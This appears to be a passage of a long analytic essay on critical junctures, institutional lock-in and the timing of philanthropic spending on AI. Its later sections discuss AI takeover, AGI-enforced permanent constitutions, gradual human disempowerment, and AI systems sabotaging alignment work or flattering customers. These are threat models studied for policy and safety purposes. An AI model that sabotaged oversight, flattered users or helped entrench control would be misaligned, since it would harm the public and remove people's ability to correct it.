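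A better approach is to list all the shocks first and then check whether each had lasting effects. Davis and Weinstein did this for Japanese cities. Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland did it for the districts of Vietnam, and found that by 2002 the most heavily bombed ones were no poorer than the others. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton listed the world's national constitutions since 1789, including failed ones, and found that about half had lasted less than twenty years. A constitution may still have effects after it ends, just as the mita did. But a funder who hopes to write lasting rules for AI would do better to base expectations of how long they will last on that figure than on the American constitution.

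## Can a critical juncture be recognised before it is over?

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton could work out how long constitutions usually last because failed constitutions leave documents behind. Nobody has kept a similar record of critical junctures. Researchers usually start from something that lasted, such as a party system, and search the past for the upheaval that produced it. Critics object that this search can't fail. If one year in ten is turbulent and a historian looks back twenty years from the birth of a lasting institution, the chance of finding at least one turbulent year is about 88% (1 − 0.9^20), even if turbulence has nothing to do with how institutions begin. A historian who finds nothing can look back further, and the search leaves out turbulent years that produced nothing lasting. A theory that can explain any outcome afterwards doesn't help a foundation decide whether to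 spend its reserve this year.

### Why junctures look clearer afterwards

Choosing cases by their outcome, as many persistence studies also do, is part of the problem. *Experiments about institutions* (Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman, 2024) points out two further drawbacks of studying a juncture after it has ended. Researchers can't find out what people believed at the time, and those beliefs matter because many people will back a reform only if they expect others to back it too. Researchers also can't run an experiment in a period that is already over.

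Knowing the result also distorts judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than people who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. This bias can lead historians to overlook real choices because the result looks inevitable, and to overestimate what anyone could have foreseen because the warning signs look obvious.

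In *The World Changed Today!*, Tarrow (2017) recalls telephoning David Collier on the morning of 11 September 2001 and opening with the words of the title. He now thinks that nobody can recognise a critical juncture as it happens. American law changed a great deal after the attacks, but partly through small steps in areas few people were watching. For example, the state secrets doctrine, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court, came to benefit government contractors in disputes over patents, employment and the environment. Tarrow admits that his remark came from horror rather than analysis. Although it was correct, a civil liberties group could not have used it to decide which lawyers to hire.

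Loose definitions make it even easier to be right in hindsight. Hogan (2019), in *The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change*, criticises early researchers for using the term as a catch-all. Some applied it to a strike or a landslide election, while Collier and Collier applied it to 23 years of Peruvian history, a period that looks to Hogan like gradual change. Therefore, if a claim about one date or institution fails, an analyst can switch to another. *The wars of independence in Spanish America as a point of inflection* (2017) describes the result in one region as "numerous critical-juncture wannabes".

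Better habits can reduce all of these problems. It is much harder to deal with a legacy that hasn't appeared yet.

### Latin America's changing verdict

After the debt crisis of 1982, governments across Latin America cut tariffs and sold state companies, a programme usually called neoliberal reform. In 1994 the political scientist Kenneth Roberts decided to write a book showing that these reforms were a new critical juncture for the region's political parties. The book took him twenty years, and his explanation changed during that time.

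Roberts's first draft held that what happened to party systems in the crisis depended largely on what they had been like before it. Then voters turned against the reforms, and the countries diverged. In Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, conservatives had led the reforms and a major left-wing party had opposed them, so angry voters had an established party to support. In Venezuela, Ecuador, Bolivia and Argentina, populist or centre-left parties had carried out the reforms themselves. Opponents there protested in the streets, and more radical parties replaced the old ones, which collapsed. Roberts (2017) explains in *Pitfalls and Opportunities* that these later reactions persuaded him that which parties had led and opposed the reforms had been decisive. He had first thought that the juncture itself settled very little, and events after it convinced him that it had settled a great deal.

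Boas (2017), in *Potential Mistakes, Plausible Options*, gives an earlier example from the same project. In 2002 Roberts published an article arguing that the reforms had weakened class-based parties and left politics to individual politicians and their patronage networks. That was accurate when he wrote it, but left-wing parties with strong support among the poor soon won power in much of the region. Collier and Collier wrote some seventy years after the junctures they studied began, and Boas thinks they would have misjudged the outcome in most of their countries if they had written in the 1940s or 1950s.

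He also suspected that the 2014 book had come too early, because right-wing victories in 2015 suggested that the unstable party systems of Argentina and Venezuela might be settling. Since then, the supposedly stable countries have also had surprises. In 2018 Brazil elected Jair Bolsonaro, whose party had won only one seat in the lower house four years earlier. In 2019 Chile had its largest protests since the return of democracy.

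Kaufman (2017), in *Great Transformations but no Critical Junctures?*, admires Roberts's comparison but is less sure than Roberts that choices made in a crisis matter much. Scholars once widely believed that pacts between rival elites would make new democracies more stable, but he sees little evidence for this in hindsight. He also wonders whether the party alignments that Roberts found will last beyond the first ten or fifteen years of this century. Both agree that a researcher needs to look back from some distance to judge.

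A foundation can't wait seventy years to find out whether a period was a critical juncture for AI. Boas suggests two tests that researchers can apply sooner: whether the change was a real break rather than a gradual development, and whether it took different forms in different countries. Passing both tests doesn't prove that a period was a critical juncture, but failing either is a good reason to drop the claim. If AI laws changed slowly and in much the same way everywhere over the next five years, people could stop calling those years a critical juncture for national AI law. The second test doesn't help with a global treaty, because there is no second world to compare.

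### Causes that come in by the back door

Even when the whole legacy is visible, a researcher may credit the juncture with something that an earlier cause produced. In an invented example based on Kaufman's elite pacts, 50 new democracies have strong political parties and 50 have weak ones. Forty of the countries with strong parties sign a pact, as do ten of those with weak parties. With or without a pact, 90% of the countries with strong parties stay stable, as do 20% of those with weak parties. This means 38 of the 50 countries with a pact stay stable (36 + 2), compared with 17 of the 50 without one (9 + 8). Pacts appear to more than double a country's chance of staying stable, but the difference arises only because countries with strong parties are more likely to sign them.

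David Waldner calls this kind of difficulty the problem of "backdoor paths" in his chapter of a 2022 volume edited by Collier and Munck. Fioretos's 2023 review of the volume describes a backdoor path as an indirect route, in which one factor affects another that then produces the outcome. Statisticians normally use the term for a common cause, like strong parties in the example, and common causes are the bigger threat to claims about junctures. Waldner wants researchers to identify these paths instead of attributing mixed results to contingency. In the example, they would compare countries with strong parties only with each other, which makes the false effect disappear. This is good advice, but it requires more cases than most historians have. Mahoney's five Central American countries would leave one or two in each group.

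Strong parties also have causes, which have causes of their own, so the search for origins could go on forever. In *The Theoretical Foundations of Critical Juncture Research*, Munck (2021) argues that researchers need to rebuild the framework on firmer foundations. According to Fioretos, Munck treats critical junctures as "qualitative novelties", meaning the appearance of something new in kind that divides history into a before and an after. That gives researchers a reason to begin their explanation there.

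Munck's proposal is useful to a planner because people can often see that something is new long before they can see its legacy. The first law or company of its kind, for example, is usually easy to spot. However, novelty is weak evidence of importance. Yashar and Mahoney disagree by about seventy years on when Central America's decisive period was, and both periods had plenty of new institutions.

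### Rules that allow a claim to fail

Critical-juncture researchers have proposed several rules to answer the charge that their claims can't be proved wrong. The simplest is to include near misses, so that researchers choose periods by how open they were to change rather than by their outcomes. This removes much of the selection problem, but it also lets someone who announces a critical juncture call it a near miss if nothing changes. They should have to show from votes, letters or minutes that change came close.

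Other rules limit which alternatives count. Kaufman cites the political scientist Jack Levy's "minimal rewrite rule", under which a historian imagines only a small, plausible change to what happened and traces its short-term effects. A stricter version allows only options that the people involved considered and narrowly rejected. This rules out imagining that a nineteenth-century dictator suddenly became a democrat.

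People can sometimes recognise a critical juncture at the time, at least when a small group is meeting to settle a single rule. The convention that wrote the American constitution is an example. On 16 July 1787, after weeks of argument, it approved a compromise that gave every state equal weight in the Senate. Five state delegations voted for it, four voted against and Massachusetts was split, so the compromise would have failed if one of the five had switched sides. The delegates later added a clause that no state could lose its equal vote without its own consent, and the arrangement survives today. By the end of the convention, a delegate could have known that the choice had been real and close, and that it would be hard to reverse.

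Even here, it isn't clear what would have followed a different vote. The small states might have accepted seats in proportion to population, or they might have walked out and left the country with no new constitution. Kaufman thinks the outcome is much harder to work out when many groups are acting at once in different places. The strict rule also leaves out options that nobody thought of. That restriction is sensible for a historian, but a planner may be able to do the most good by proposing a new option.

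Another approach is to fix the criteria in advance. Hogan requires change to be significant, swift and enduring, although nobody can check whether it endures in time to act. Hogan and Doyle (2007), in *The Importance of Ideas*, called earlier frameworks "entirely postdictive" and tried to add a prediction. In their model, a crisis first discredits the ideas behind a policy. If reformers then unite around new ideas and have a political leader who can carry them into government, the policy's goals will change. Otherwise the government will only adjust its methods.

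Hogan illustrates the model with Mexico, which announced in August 1982 that it couldn't pay the interest on its foreign debt. The new president, Miguel de la Madrid, gathered allies around the idea of opening the economy, and his first budget aimed to halve the deficit. Mexico then moved away from decades of protecting its industries. The case fits the model well, but Hogan chose it long after the result was known, so it doesn't show that the model can predict.

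Hogan and Doyle, in *A Comparative Framework*, put their model to a harder test using Ireland and Sweden. They raised the number of indicators of an economic crisis from ten to seventeen and required two-thirds of those with data to point to one. They found that a government could transform its policy without a measurable crisis, and that it could be enough for people to believe there was one. They also called some of their original thresholds arbitrary. This is how criteria set in advance should work, since the model could be proved wrong and they reported that part of it was. However, their revised version gives more weight to perceptions, which are harder to measure, and one of their methods was to search texts for the word "crisis".

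### Twelve million newspaper articles

*Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold* (Callen, Levy and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, measures perceptions on a far larger scale. It treats critical junctures as moments when people are unsure which institutions they will end up with, which could include the old ones. The researchers trained a classifier built on a large language model to detect this uncertainty in text. They ran it on 11.95 million articles published in The Times of London between 1800 and 2019, and focused their analysis on the years from 1900.

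The resulting index is high in some periods when institutions were in doubt but survived, so it can pick up near misses that a list of reforms would leave out. It also signalled major upheavals, including the First World War, earlier than established measures of geopolitical and economic risk did. Because it scores every period the same way, historians can use it to compare candidate junctures. Callen and colleagues report that institutional uncertainty in Britain and the United States is now as high as it was in the early 1940s, and that other leading measures do not show this.

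One established measure, the geopolitical risk index of Caldara and Iacoviello, counts newspaper articles about tensions between countries. It spikes around the two world wars, the start of the Korean War, the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September. But international danger and doubt about institutions can easily occur without each other. The missile crisis could have killed millions of people, but it gave the British little reason to doubt that their parliament would continue if they survived.

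The Times index is the best answer so far to the complaint that researchers choose cases in hindsight, because journalists wrote the articles without knowing what would happen next. However, the language model that labels the articles may have been trained on modern histories, so it could treat a worried article from 1913 as more significant than a similar one from 1903. Researchers can guard against this by removing names and dates from the text, or by comparing the model's labels with those of people who have read only the article.

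An index of institutional uncertainty probably also depends on the choice of classifier and the threshold for counting an article. When Hartley (2025) revisited a well-known newspaper index of economic policy uncertainty in *Narratives to Numbers*, a language model trained on human judgements found nearly twice as many relevant articles as a keyword search. Changing the classifier or the threshold also changed what the index captured and how it related to investment returns. Even a perfect classifier would measure only what one London newspaper reported, and it may have reported doubts about Parliament long before doubts about a government in Central America.

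For a funder, the number of false alarms matters as much as the length of the warning. Suppose five years in a century are real critical junctures, and an alarm based on the index goes off in four of them. If it also goes off in 10% of the other 95 years, fewer than one alarm in three will be real (4 / 13.5 ≈ 30%). A foundation that spent its whole reserve at the first alarm would probably waste it. These rates are invented, but researchers could estimate the real ones by comparing past alarms with an independent list of events. Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a database that could help. The database uses newspaper text to record coups, attacks on judges and similar disruptions in more than 170 countries.

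### Uncertainty without influence

Even a perfect measure of perceived uncertainty would not show that anyone's choices were about to matter, because people can be uncertain about something that is already settled. After the polls close on election night, people may not know the result, but voters can no longer change it. Similarly, outsiders may wonder for months which safety rules an AI company will adopt when its directors have already decided.

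The opposite also happens. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome had enormous effects, but the people who negotiated it didn't foresee them, and newspapers would have had little reason to report that Europe's legal future was in doubt. An index based on public worry will tend to miss decisions that seem technical. Some important decisions about AI may well seem technical too, such as how a standards committee defines a test.

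High uncertainty also doesn't show that the result will last. Argentina's Supreme Court was repeatedly in doubt after 1947 because no settlement held. Kaufman suggests judging durability early by looking at people's reasons to keep or abandon an arrangement. In 1787, for example, every small state had an obvious reason to defend its equal vote, and the constitution gave it the power to do so. An analyst can examine such reasons and powers as soon as a rule exists.

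### The odds against a hinge

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". William MacAskill argued against this in a 2020 paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* He measures a time's influence by how much good an altruist could do with extra resources that had to be spent at that time. On this measure, the present could be the hinge if humanity is passing through a temporary period of great danger, or if some set of values is about to become permanent. MacAskill thinks both are possible but doubts that the present is the most influential time.

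MacAskill's first argument is about probability. If civilisation lasts for a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is this one is one in a million. Even evidence 1,000 times more likely to turn up in the most influential century than in any other would raise that chance only to about one in a thousand. He accepts that the present is unusual, since humanity still lives on one planet and its economy is growing very fast, but he doesn't think this is nearly strong enough evidence.

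Toby Ord argued in reply to an earlier version that the centuries shouldn't start with equal weight. An early catastrophe or permanent settlement rules out any later one, so early centuries deserve more weight. If each century has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event, provided none has happened before, the same evidence raises the chance for this century to about 50%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the starting assumption, and historical evidence is little help in choosing one.

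Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that today's growth can't be typical of the future. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years, and the galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms. This is a strong reason to think that the present era is unusual, but a weaker reason to think that people can steer it, since fast growth might also make the future harder to control.

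MacAskill's second argument is that people's ability to influence the long-term future has been rising. An altruist in 1600 knew nothing about climate change or engineered viruses and would have struggled to help. Today's altruists may seem just as ill-equipped to people in 2200, which is a reason to save money for those later people to use. But the trend will continue only if nobody destroys civilisation or makes its institutions permanent. Andreas Mogensen criticised both arguments in a 2022 reply and found MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous.

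MacAskill's argument is a good reason to doubt confident claims that this is the most important century in history, but a foundation can accept it and still spend its money on AI now. The foundation only has to compare the years in which it could realistically spend. If it expects to exist for thirty years, and each is initially equally likely to be the best year to spend, then evidence that is 29 times more likely if this year is the best than if it isn't would raise the chance that it is to 50%. That is still demanding, but far easier than overcoming odds of a million to one. MacAskill himself later co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which urges people to start work before AI speeds up.

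### What a testable claim about AI would state

In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, by the end of the century human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism, or a single government would rule the world. None of the three happened. Russell's defenders can say the danger was real and humanity was lucky. They may be right, but they need evidence of how close the world came to any of these outcomes. At least he gave a deadline and named the outcomes, so people could see that something in his reasoning had gone wrong.

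Few warnings about AI windows are as specific. The table breaks down a hypothetical claim about one American law.

| What to state | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome that is open | Whether US law requires outside testing of AI models that companies use only internally | Congress never seriously considers the question |
| When the window opens and closes | It opens when AI does half of the research at a leading company and closes 18 months later | Congress finds it just as easy to act five years later |
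| Who can choose, and between what | Congressional leaders can pass a binding rule, a voluntary standard or nothing | Later evidence shows that only one option ever had enough support |
| What will keep the result in place | Companies organise their research around the rule and resist changes to it | Congress reverses the rule within five years at little cost |
| How likely the claim is | 60% | Claims given 60% come true much less often than that |

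*The parts of a testable claim about an AI window.*

The last row requires a record of many claims. One failure is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave a 60% chance, but if only five of twenty such claims came true, a funder should stop relying on that forecaster. The forecaster also has to write down every claim before the window opens.

Ajeya Cotra's twelve-month estimate is more specific than most because she describes what would open and close the window. To make it a testable claim about a critical juncture, she would also have to say which decisions will be open in those months, who can make them, and what would still be possible in month thirteen if she were wrong.

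## How advanced AI could make an arrangement permanent

Few political decisions have been impossible to reverse a century later, let alone after just over a year. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and the Aztec empire about a hundred. When economists look for the effects of much older events, they mostly find small ones that are hard to confirm. A sceptic can reasonably expect the effects of this decade's decisions about AI to fade too.

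MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, replies that history was so changeable for specific reasons, which AI could remove. Rulers died, and they couldn't fix their successors' values or build institutions that would reliably pursue their aims without them. Rebels, foreign armies, new technologies and the rulers' own mistakes brought down many regimes that survived a succession.

MacAskill also doubts that the effects of all past actions have faded. Extinct species have stayed extinct, and early inventions made every later generation richer. These are fair examples, but few of the people responsible were trying to shape the distant future.

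Many people who make the wash-out objection exempt human extinction, because it seems obviously permanent. MacAskill doubts this exemption. He puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50% if humans died out but most other mammals survived. Even if none did, he thinks there is a roughly even chance that aliens would one day settle this part of space. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives here, so its long-term value depends on whether humans would do better than their replacements. The same is true of preventing an AI takeover, since the AI would probably build its own civilisation. A sceptic who is willing to compare humans with their replacements can't refuse on principle to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

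### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a fall in uncertainty about how a feature of society will turn out in the long run. There must be notable uncertainty before a certain time, and far fewer possibilities with more than a trivial probability afterwards. Extinction would meet this definition, as would the departure of many independent groups for distant parts of space, if nobody could ever coordinate them all again as a result.

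An arrangement can be locked in and still change over time. If two countries raced to build superintelligence and the winner became permanently dominant, its government might change many times over the following centuries. The outcome of the race would still have locked something in, because the futures that the other country's system could have led to would no longer be possible.

A definition based on uncertainty has to specify whose uncertainty it means, because a historian who opens a sealed archive becomes less uncertain without locking anything in. To judge how stable something is, Finnveden and colleagues use the uncertainty of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. This observer knows far more than any living person but still can't predict the weather or the DNA of people not yet born.

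Other writers define lock-in differently. *The Precipice*, by Toby Ord, describes it as key aspects of the future becoming almost impossible to change. MacAskill objects that this leaves out the case of a ruler who could change course at any time but never will. *what is lock in*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further definitions, including one under which something is locked in if it will very probably stay true for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from a thoughtful society that has become unlikely to change its mind. Lock-in can therefore be good or bad, and most people would welcome, for example, a permanent end to the use of weapons that could destroy civilisation.

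MacAskill mostly avoids the term "lock-in" and writes about "persistent path-dependence" instead. An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future will be.

### A constitution that enforces itself

In his version of Finnveden and colleagues' main argument, MacAskill imagines that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. That power could align an AGI with the constitution, empower the AGI to enforce it, store copies of the AGI in many places, and regularly check the working systems against the original.

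Aligning the AGI requires giving it a chosen goal and confirming that it has that goal. Nobody can yet do this reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of the task. Human-level AI would be enough, so people wouldn't have to control something far cleverer than themselves. A dominant power could ban competing systems and test its own for as long as it liked. It could also settle for an AGI that roughly shared its values, if the alternative was many generations of human successors who might share them even less.

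However, a power can ban its competitors only once it is dominant. Before then, it would probably be racing them and have much less time for testing. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if people deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, AI systems may end up ruling the world themselves. That arrangement could also be permanent, even though nobody would have chosen it.

Empowering the AGI removes the need for human helpers. Many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces join in or stand aside, and machines loyal to the constitution would do neither. This plan assumes a dominant power willing to give up control. A leader who wanted the option to change their mind would keep a way to overrule the AGI, and the constitution would then last only as long as the leader supported it. Finnveden and colleagues say that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could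 never change.

They do show that enforcement could become affordable. They estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. Using that much computing power to watch each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times world output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion, around 6% of today's output. At the historical rates they cite, in which prices fell by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, that would take 8 to 26 years. A regime might also need much less surveillance than this, since it would mainly have to stop people from building terrible weapons, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

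The copies protect the constitution from accidents. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and the institution follows the majority. With three copies, the chance of a corrupted majority is about 1 in 3,400, and with five it is about 1 in 100,000. This calculation assumes the copies fail independently. An asteroid strike in one place wouldn't affect copies elsewhere, but every copy would preserve a flaw in the original.

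Checking the AGI against a restored original is meant to catch slow changes in its goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. It assumes that the original can understand a changed world without changing itself. For example, the original might one day have to decide whether a constitution that protects "people" also covers digital minds. It would first have to learn about centuries of events, and its verdict might depend on the order in which it heard the arguments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and comparing their answers. If the copies disagreed, a very cautious institution could avoid the question or even halt research in philosophy and technology.

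Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about alignment and drift than about storage or defence, because they can't rule out every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. These estimates concern what a determined power could achieve, and are much weaker evidence of whether any power will try.

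The same technology could help enforce the pact described earlier, in which the winner of a race to superintelligence shares the gains. Two countries could in principle have an AGI enforce it, provided each could verify that all of the other's military and police systems would obey the pact. Verifying this would take much better methods for reading an AI system's goals than anyone has today.

### Longer lives and fewer disruptions

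A ruler who never aged would not need a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to copy his personality and filling the Politburo and army with copies. The copies would do more to preserve a dictatorship than the ruler's long life, because most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than old age. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged.

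People could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, with makers who choose what those systems want. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of the regime, and would not need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, each generation might give the next its own moral views and so lose a common source of moral progress. People might also learn to edit their own minds, and a believer could ensure that no future evidence would change their faith.

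Other developments would reduce the shocks that have brought down regimes in the past. At technological maturity, when nearly everything that can be invented has been, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power. A single power ruling the world would have no foreign enemies. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each hold their territory indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but an army travelling between stars might be visible years before it arrived. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that whole star systems will be easy to defend. He doesn't count such fixed borders as lock-in, because ideas could still cross them.

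To last, a regime needs both people or machines that continue to support it and protection from anything that might overthrow it. An immortal ruler can still lose a war to strong enemies, and even if a society is perfectly secure, its people can decide to change how it is run.

### How a ten-year regime could last ten thousand

A regime doesn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which each period of secure rule gives a regime the means to secure a longer one. The name comes from the idea in ageing research that people could live indefinitely, even without a complete cure, if medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged.

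Suppose a government is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure the next twenty, then forty, and so on. Ten such terms add up to 10,230 years. If it has a 95% chance of getting through each term, its chance of surviving all ten is about 0.60 (0.95^10). If the chance of failure instead starts at 5% and halves with each term, its chance of surviving indefinitely is about 0.90.

| How the regime develops | After 100 years | After 10,230 years | After 1 million years | Forever |
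|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every term lasts 10 years, with a 5% risk of failure | 60% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| Terms double in length, with a 5% risk in each | 84% | 60% | 43% | 0 |
| Terms double in length and the 5% risk halves each time | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

*The chance that a regime is still in power, assuming that the risk is spread evenly within each term.*

MacAskill gives the general condition for permanence. If h(t) is the regime's risk of ending at time t, its chance of surviving forever is

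exp(−∫₀^∞ h(t) dt),

which is above zero only if the integral is finite. The risk therefore has to fall faster than 1/t. In the middle row of the table it falls at roughly the rate of 1/t, which isn't quite fast enough, so the regime is certain to end eventually. But it still has a 43% chance of lasting a million years, which is permanent for most practical purposes.

Nearly all of that durability comes from the doubling. For a term of 5,120 years to be as safe as the first ten, the average annual risk has to be 512 times lower. Past regimes give little reason to expect such a drop, since half of all national constitutions have lasted less than twenty years. AI-enforced institutions might be different, but a government that has kept power for ten years hasn't yet shown that it can keep it for the next twenty.

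### Losing control without a decisive moment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reach a permanent outcome without a dominant power or a constitution. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do both because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people in order to work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and officials, as well as soldiers who might refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

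AI could put every government in that position. A company that insists on human approval for each decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. As wages shrink, the government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies, which can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on one system to correct another, because the same pressures affect them all. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

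At first, people might grow richer while their share of influence fell, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. The early stage would look like prosperity, so people would get no warning from economic growth.

An arrangement might become permanent without a decisive moment. Suppose human influence over important decisions falls by 5% each year, and people can restore it only while they still have at least half of their original influence. They would lose that ability in the fourteenth year (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49). Nothing unusual would happen that year, and the loss of influence would be slightly smaller than the year before. In Capoccia and Kelemen's terms, this is a tipping point and not a critical juncture.

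*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes how the first loss might lead to the second. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and delegate more to AI, and people then lose the skills they would need to challenge its decisions. That is plausible for a difficult skill such as auditing a bank, but people can relearn skills, so the loss would be permanent only if something also stopped them from doing so.

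People might not notice in time that an arrangement was becoming permanent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control over military systems might go undetected until commanders had ceded their authority. It repeats a call by Kulveit and colleagues for research on where the thresholds lie. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for early signs in people's everyday use of chatbots. It suggests that teams of people and AI could displace purely human teams even if the mixed teams' work systematically expressed values that the people wouldn't have chosen on their own. Still, it treats disempowerment in a conversation as less permanent and pervasive than the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe, and someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot can stop using it.

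### Who would lose power, and would they resist?

Critics have asked who would lose power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. Somebody would still own the companies and the chips, and governments could heavily tax any wages AI systems earned. According to the notes, there is no reason to expect the few dozen people who run the leading companies and states to compete until they had all lost control, particularly if honest AI advisers were warning them. The notes estimate that complete human disempowerment with aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

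This is a strong objection to the claim that everybody loses power, but it is much less reassuring to people outside those few dozen. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes such an outcome as a tail risk, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Ownership may also protect owners less than the notes assume. British kings kept most of their formal powers while ministers gradually took over the decisions, and the owners of AI companies could lose control in the same way if they approved whatever their systems recommended.

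The notes also argue that partial alignment may not last. Gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other AI risks if AI systems are somewhat misaligned but not actively seeking power. During that period, developers would be using millions of fast AI systems to work on alignment. They would either make good progress, which would remove much of the danger, or fail because the systems sabotaged the work, which would be a more familiar kind of takeover. The notes also allow for a third possibility, in which developers know how to build honest AI but customers prefer systems that flatter them.

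In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but little that makes them better, and that they treat the public almost as spectators. His examples of resistance are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths, which would make a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

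He is right that people would probably fight back, but his examples don't show that they would win. The Luddites lost, and the writers won some protections because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that employers will stop needing people. Strikes and tax revolts may therefore work well for a while and then hardly at all. Regional differences could preserve alternatives, unless the countries that kept people in charge fell behind economically or militarily.

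### What the two routes imply for timing

If the danger is an AI-enforced constitution, the best time to prevent it is before one power becomes dominant, when the people deciding who controls AGI and whether anyone can amend its instructions have far more influence than they will afterward. In the most durable case in the table, about half of the regime's total risk of falling comes in its first ten years and about three-quarters in its first thirty, so opponents who wait for it to weaken with age will have missed most of their chance to bring it down.

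The deadline may also come before AGI does. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity, because a government that secured itself for ten years by ordinary means could still be in power when better tools arrived. A foundation that plans to spend its reserve when AI reaches a chosen level of ability could be too late, even if it measured that ability perfectly. But nobody can yet distinguish a government on this path from one that will last only ten years, so this possibility is a poor reason to spend the whole reserve now.

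Gradual disempowerment would offer no comparable year to save for. The Alignment Forum notes suggest leaving most of the work until later, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have stronger AI to help them. But people may have less influence by then. If influence falls by 5% a year and a campaign's effect is proportional to what remains, the same campaign achieves only 36% as much after twenty years. Waiting is better only if improved knowledge and tools make campaigns more than about 5% more effective each year. That may well happen while the decline is slow and visible, but the improvements wouldn't help after people had passed an unseen threshold.

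Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause a sudden break. Just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail, workers or governments who expected to lose everything might revolt or go to war before AI had changed very much. A gradual process could therefore contain short periods of real choice, possibly caused by people's fears rather than by AI's capabilities.

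### How much could this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or AI disempowerment. He presents the figure as his own judgement rather than the output of a model.

Suppose, for example, that the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The variance in its value is 2,500. If people in 2100 could predict the outcome with 79% confidence, the variance would fall by a third, to about 1,670. MacAskill therefore expects far more to be settled this century than in any earlier one, but most of the uncertainty to remain.

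Timing is one weak point. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three, and expects many of the mechanisms for lock-in to follow in quick succession. Finnveden and colleagues make a more general argument that doesn't depend on a date. If society has a fixed chance each century of entering a state it will never leave, it will eventually enter one. At 1% per century, the chance is 63% over ten thousand years. This is a good reason to expect lock-in eventually, but in that example the chance of it happening this century is only 1%.

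The number of mechanisms is also weaker evidence for lock-in than it seems. If four independent mechanisms each had a 10% chance of locking in something important, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did. But most of the mechanisms depend on powerful people who want to lock in the future, and several also depend on AI systems staying loyal for centuries. If all of them required such loyalty, and the chance of achieving it were 15%, their combined chance couldn't exceed 15%, however many there were.

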